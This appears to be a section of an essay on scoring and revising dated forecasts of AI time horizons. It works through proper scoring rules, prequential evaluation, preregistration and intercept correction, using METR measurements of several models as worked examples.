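A forecaster who freezes their own files still has to account for changes in the measure. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a "versioned measurement system". Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on both its old and its new task suite. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Someone who had forecast four doublings on the old suite should therefore expect about 4.8 on the new one, with a range of 4.1 to 5.6. This conversion is rough, but it is much better than comparing the two suites directly.

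Definitions also change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch clarified which models in its database count as frontier models in May 2025. Anyone making a forecast about "frontier models" needs to state which version of the definition applies.

### Scoring rules

A median alone can't show how confident a forecaster was, so the frozen forecast should give probabilities for the whole range of results. A scoring rule then turns the forecast and the result into a penalty, where lower is better. The rule is "proper" if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they really believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this as

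S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P

where Q is the forecaster's belief, P is the forecast they publish, and S is the penalty they expect.

Some natural scoring rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the published probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Publishing 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but publishing 100% gives only 0.30, so the rule rewards false certainty. The Brier score squares the distance. Publishing 70% then gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while publishing 100% still gives 0.30, so the forecaster does better by publishing the honest probability.

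For a quantity such as the time horizon, forecasters can use the logarithmic score, −log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the forecast's probability density at the result y. A forecast that scores one bit lower than another had twice the density at y. Forecasters can also use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the distance between the whole forecast distribution and the result.

Waghmare and Ziegel explain that two proper scoring rules may rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the forecaster should choose the rule before seeing the result. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the logarithmic score, partly because changing the variable's scale doesn't change how forecasts compare. This is useful for time horizons, which people report in both minutes and doublings.

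### A worked score

Suppose two forecasters had fixed their predictions of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in advance, by extending METR's trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One used a doubling time of 207 days and got a median of 191 minutes, and the other used 89 days and got 899 minutes. Both forecasts follow a bell curve on the log scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. METR measured 719 minutes.

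With z as the distance from the median in doublings, the density is e^(−z²/2) / √(2π):

| | Slow forecast | Fast forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 191 minutes | 899 minutes |
| Distance of the result from the median | 1.91 doublings above | 0.32 doublings below |
| Density at the result | 0.064 | 0.379 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.96 bits | 1.40 bits |
| CRPS | 1.37 doublings | 0.27 doublings |

The ratio of the densities is 0.379 / 0.064 = 5.9, so the result favours the fast forecast by about 6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely should now give the fast one a probability of 86%. The example only illustrates the method, because nobody had the 89-day rate in February 2025.

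The answer depends heavily on the width of the forecasts. The same result favours the fast forecast by only 1.6 to 1 if the standard deviation is two doublings, but by more than 1,000 to 1 if it is half a doubling. Forecasters therefore have to freeze the width along with the median.

The choice of scale can even reverse the ranking. If METR had measured 500 minutes, the logarithmic score would have favoured the fast forecast by 1.8 to 1 on either scale. The CRPS would also have favoured the fast forecast in doublings (0.50 against 0.90), but it would have favoured the slow forecast in minutes (about 202 against 271), because the fast forecast's errors are larger on that scale.

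### Predict, then score

One score is seldom enough to choose between two forecasts. Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) describes a "prequential" method for evaluating a series of forecasts. The forecaster predicts the next result, scores the prediction, updates the model with the result, and predicts again. The total score measures how well the model predicts, with no credit for fitting results it has already used.

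*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares the prequential method with cross-validation, in which analysts repeatedly leave out part of the data and predict it from the rest. Cross-validation may use later results to help predict earlier ones, but in the prequential method the forecaster predicts each result exactly once, without using later results.

Under Dawid's weak prequential principle, a forecaster's score depends only on the published numbers and what happened, not on the method behind the numbers. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) gives the example of a Chicago weather forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. The stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, so the forecaster was evidently doing a good job, and nobody needed to know the method to judge that. The principle suits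 AI forecasting because it lets formal models and experts' hunches be scored in the same way.

The next table applies the method to four of METR's measurements, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon. Each forecast starts from the measured horizon of the previous model.

| Next model | Forecast at 207 days per doubling | Forecast at 89 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 104 minutes | 215 minutes | 214 minutes |
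| Claude Opus 4.5 | 308 minutes | 500 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 409 minutes | 565 minutes | 719 minutes |

The slow rate predicts the second of the three results better than the fast rate does. With a standard deviation of one doubling, the three results together favour the fast rate by only 1.8 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 for a single long forecast. One reason is that each restart discards the slow rate's earlier errors. Another is that one doubling is a very wide standard deviation for a forecast only two to five months ahead. With half a doubling, the odds are 11 to 1. A forecaster should therefore also fix in advance a rule for how the standard deviation grows with the length of the forecast.

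Forecasts of the distant future are harder to evaluate this way. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid explains that his theory works for predictions one step ahead, but he says of predicting a week ahead every day, "I don't know what to do with it." Someone who forecasts AI progress a year ahead every month has a similar problem, since successive forecasts cover eleven of the same months. Twelve successes in a row may therefore be little more evidence than one. It helps to pair every distant forecast with one for the next model or the next quarter.

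### Preregistration and rival analyses

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the data to be collected and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It is common in medical trials, where researchers could otherwise test many outcomes and report only the ones that worked. Epoch AI did part of this when it chose six months as its main forecasting distance before comparing its eight curves.

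A plan made in advance may still be a poor one, so the analyst should also report what happens under the other reasonable choices. METR's alternative treatments of the Opus 4.6 data show how much this can matter. With the medians of the two frozen forecasts unchanged, each treatment gives different odds:

| Treatment of the data | Opus 4.6's horizon | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| METR's published method | 12.0 hours | 5.9 to 1 for the fast forecast |
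| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours | 2.3 to 1 for the fast forecast |
| One slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.9 to 1 for the fast forecast |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7.6 hours | 1.4 to 1 for the fast forecast |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 1.1 to 1 for the fast forecast |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours | 2.3 to 1 for the slow forecast |

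Without a plan, a supporter of either forecast could pick a favourable row. If both sides had named METR's published method in advance, the fast forecast would win, and the other rows would show that it won narrowly. Nguyen and Fithian similarly plot their own time-horizon estimates over METR's on one chart.

### Correcting a forecast without explaining the miss

A forecaster can make the next prediction more accurate without knowing why the last one missed. Economists do this routinely.

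*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) divides forecast error into seven sources, including omitted variables, badly estimated coefficients and inaccurate data. It attributes most systematic failures to location shifts, in which the average level or growth rate of a series moves to a new value. A model that still assumes the old average keeps missing in the same direction. Many of the other errors mainly add scatter, making individual forecasts worse without pushing them all to one side.

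The simplest remedy is intercept correction, which adds the forecasting model's latest error to its new forecasts. Opus 4.6 was 1.9 doublings above the 207-day trend, so the correction raises the whole line by that amount without changing its slope. The original line gives 4.3 hours for 8 May 2026, and the corrected line gives 16.3. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" that day. A forecaster can make this correction without taking a view on whether reinforcement learning, better data or AI assistance caused the gap.

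It has a cost, however. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested it on a model of British wages, prices and unemployment. They estimated the model on data up to the end of 1979 and used it to forecast the period up to early 1993, when the old relationships between the three no longer held. Combining the bias and the scatter they report gives these typical errors for wages:

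| Forecast distance | No correction | Latest error added | Average of the last four errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 years | 8.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 years | 9.6% | 12.6% | 9.0% |

At three years, adding the latest error reduced the bias from 8.9% to 3.2% but more than tripled the scatter, from 3.7% to 12.2%. The latest error contains some of the shift and some noise, and the correction carries both forward. Averaging four errors reduces the noise.

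Suppose a trend has the right slope, its level has shifted by δ doublings, and each measured horizon has independent noise with standard deviation s. The expected squared error is δ² + s² without a correction, and s² + s²/k after adding the average of the last k errors, so the correction helps if the shift is larger than s/√k. If s is half a doubling, a correction based on one model helps when the shift exceeds half a doubling. With four models, the threshold is a quarter of a doubling, provided that all four came out after the shift.

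An intercept correction doesn't help for long if the slope has changed. For that case, Clements and Hendry also discuss a device that assumes the next period's growth will equal the last period's. It adapts quickly, because the latest growth already includes the effect of every cause, known or unknown. But a forecaster who uses it can easily mistake noise for a change in growth. For example, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon includes both 6 and 12 hours. If the true value was 12 hours, the time horizon grew between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at a rate of one doubling every two months, but if it was 6 hours, the rate was one doubling every 14 months.

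Revised data cause a similar problem. Clements and Hendry show that if economists estimate a model on final data but start the forecast from a first estimate, the difference between the two estimates can look like a location shift. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours and later revised it to 12. Anyone who fitted a trend to the corrected values but started it from the first figure would have made every later forecast more than a quarter of a doubling too high.

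A causal explanation is more useful than a correction when the cause is about to change. Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning implies that progress will slow once that training takes up a large share of computation, and no correction based on past errors could have predicted this. Clements and Hendry concede that their fast-adapting device tracks events after they happen and doesn't really forecast them. Causes also matter to anyone who wants to influence the outcome. A regulator considering limits on computation needs to know how much progress depends on it, and even an accurate trend line can't show that.

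When progress has clearly departed from a forecast but the cause is disputed, the forecaster can publish one revision that corrects the trend line without assuming a cause, and a separate revision for each proposed cause. Each causal revision then has to predict better than the corrected trend line, which is harder than beating the original forecast, which has already failed.

### Factors nobody has thought of

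The next miss may come from a cause no one has identified. Forecasters can still allow for the effect of such a cause, even though they can't model it.

One way to set the width of a revised forecast is to use the size of past forecast errors. *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Modelling* warns that estimates of uncertainty based on how well a model fits past data are too small. The scatter around a fitted line doesn't include the chance that the trend will change. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast ranged from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a little over 0.8 doublings. Using the older trend's miss of 1.9 doublings as the standard deviation would have widened that range to between 8 and 73 hours. One miss is too little data for a good estimate, so a forecaster with a longer record should use all their past forecasts made equally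 far ahead, including the accurate ones.

Another option is to spread the weight over several models. A half-and-half mixture of the two frozen forecasts scores 2.2 bits on Opus 4.6, compared with 1.4 for the fast forecast and 4.0 for the slow one. If the forecaster starts with equal weights on k models and updates them by Bayes' rule, the mixture's total score is at most log₂ k bits worse than the best model's (one bit for two models), however many results come in.

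The forecaster can also allow for surprises by giving some weight to a wider distribution. Suppose 90% of a forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling and the other 10% has the same median but a standard deviation of four doublings. Compared with using the narrower distribution alone, the log score is 0.1 bits worse if the result hits the median and more than 11 bits better if the result is five doublings away.

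Averaging several models protects against their individual mistakes but not against a mistake they share. Clements and Hendry compare averaging to holding a portfolio of shares, which helps only if the shares don't all fall together. They cite James Stock and Mark Watson's study of the 2001 US recession, which building permits and consumer confidence failed to signal. Combining forecasts from many indicators reduced the squared error by only about 5% compared with a simple benchmark.

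*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends comparing trends in computation, benchmark saturation and time horizons, since no single trend can predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Missing data make this difficult. In Costa's sample, only seven systems have both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems have no estimate of training computation. Forecasting models can also share assumptions. One timelines model that METR lists among its staff's work is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separately built models.

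### Dated forecasts of AI progress

Several forecasters already follow parts of the procedure. The AI Futures Project published an updated model on the last day of 2025 and a survey in January for people to predict benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion in 2026. It also published a post on how its forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*. Cotra dated her January forecasts and, when she revised them, restated the old figures. Formal preregistration seems rare.

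Ho and colleagues published a forecast that can clearly fail. They expect a frontier score of about 4.4 on their capability scale by October 2028, equivalent to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval extends 2.7 doublings below the central estimate but only 0.8 above it, so a horizon one doubling longer than expected would fall outside it. They call the forecast naive and note that AI help with research could speed up progress, but a reader in 2028 should hold them to the published interval. That reader will also need their 2025 conversion from capability scores to time horizons, and tasks long enough to measure such horizons.

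*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a "time capsule" of language models' predictions about results after April 2026. Nearly all the predicted scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, are close to the maximum. These predictions are dated and easy to check, but they will be little help in judging which forecaster is better, because the benchmarks leave almost no room for disagreement. A useful test needs a measure on which rival versions of a forecast differ by more than the measurement error.

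### Two objections

Wide intervals can make a forecast almost impossible to refute. A forecaster who gives a range from one hour to one year will rarely be wrong, and may present this as humility. Counting how often results fall inside the interval doesn't solve the problem, since the widest intervals would score best.

The logarithmic score penalizes vague forecasts. If a result falls at the median, a forecast with a standard deviation of three doublings gives it only a third of the density that a forecast with the same median and a standard deviation of one doubling would. The wider forecast loses 1.6 bits, and three such results favor the narrower one by 27 to 1. A forecaster who issues only one prediction, for 2035, avoids this penalty for years, which is another reason to require predictions for the next few months. A forecaster whose 80% intervals contain every result for several years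 should narrow them, just as one whose intervals contain only half the results should widen them.

The second objection is that strict rules slow down learning in a fast-moving field. A forecaster who waits for a clean test may still be publishing last year's numbers when a developer has to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration.

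A forecaster can publish a new version on the day of the miss, use it for decisions straight away, and correct its level before knowing the cause. They need to wait for later data only before claiming that the new version has been confirmed. When a decision can't wait, the mixture gives the best available probability, and the decision-maker can also consider which error would do more harm.

Frequent revision creates one problem that the rules can't remove. Among twenty versions, one will probably look good by luck. As a rough allowance based on the bound for mixtures, someone who picks the best of twenty after seeing the results should subtract log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, from its lead. The fast forecast led the slow one by 2.6 bits on Opus 4.6, so that deduction would erase its lead.
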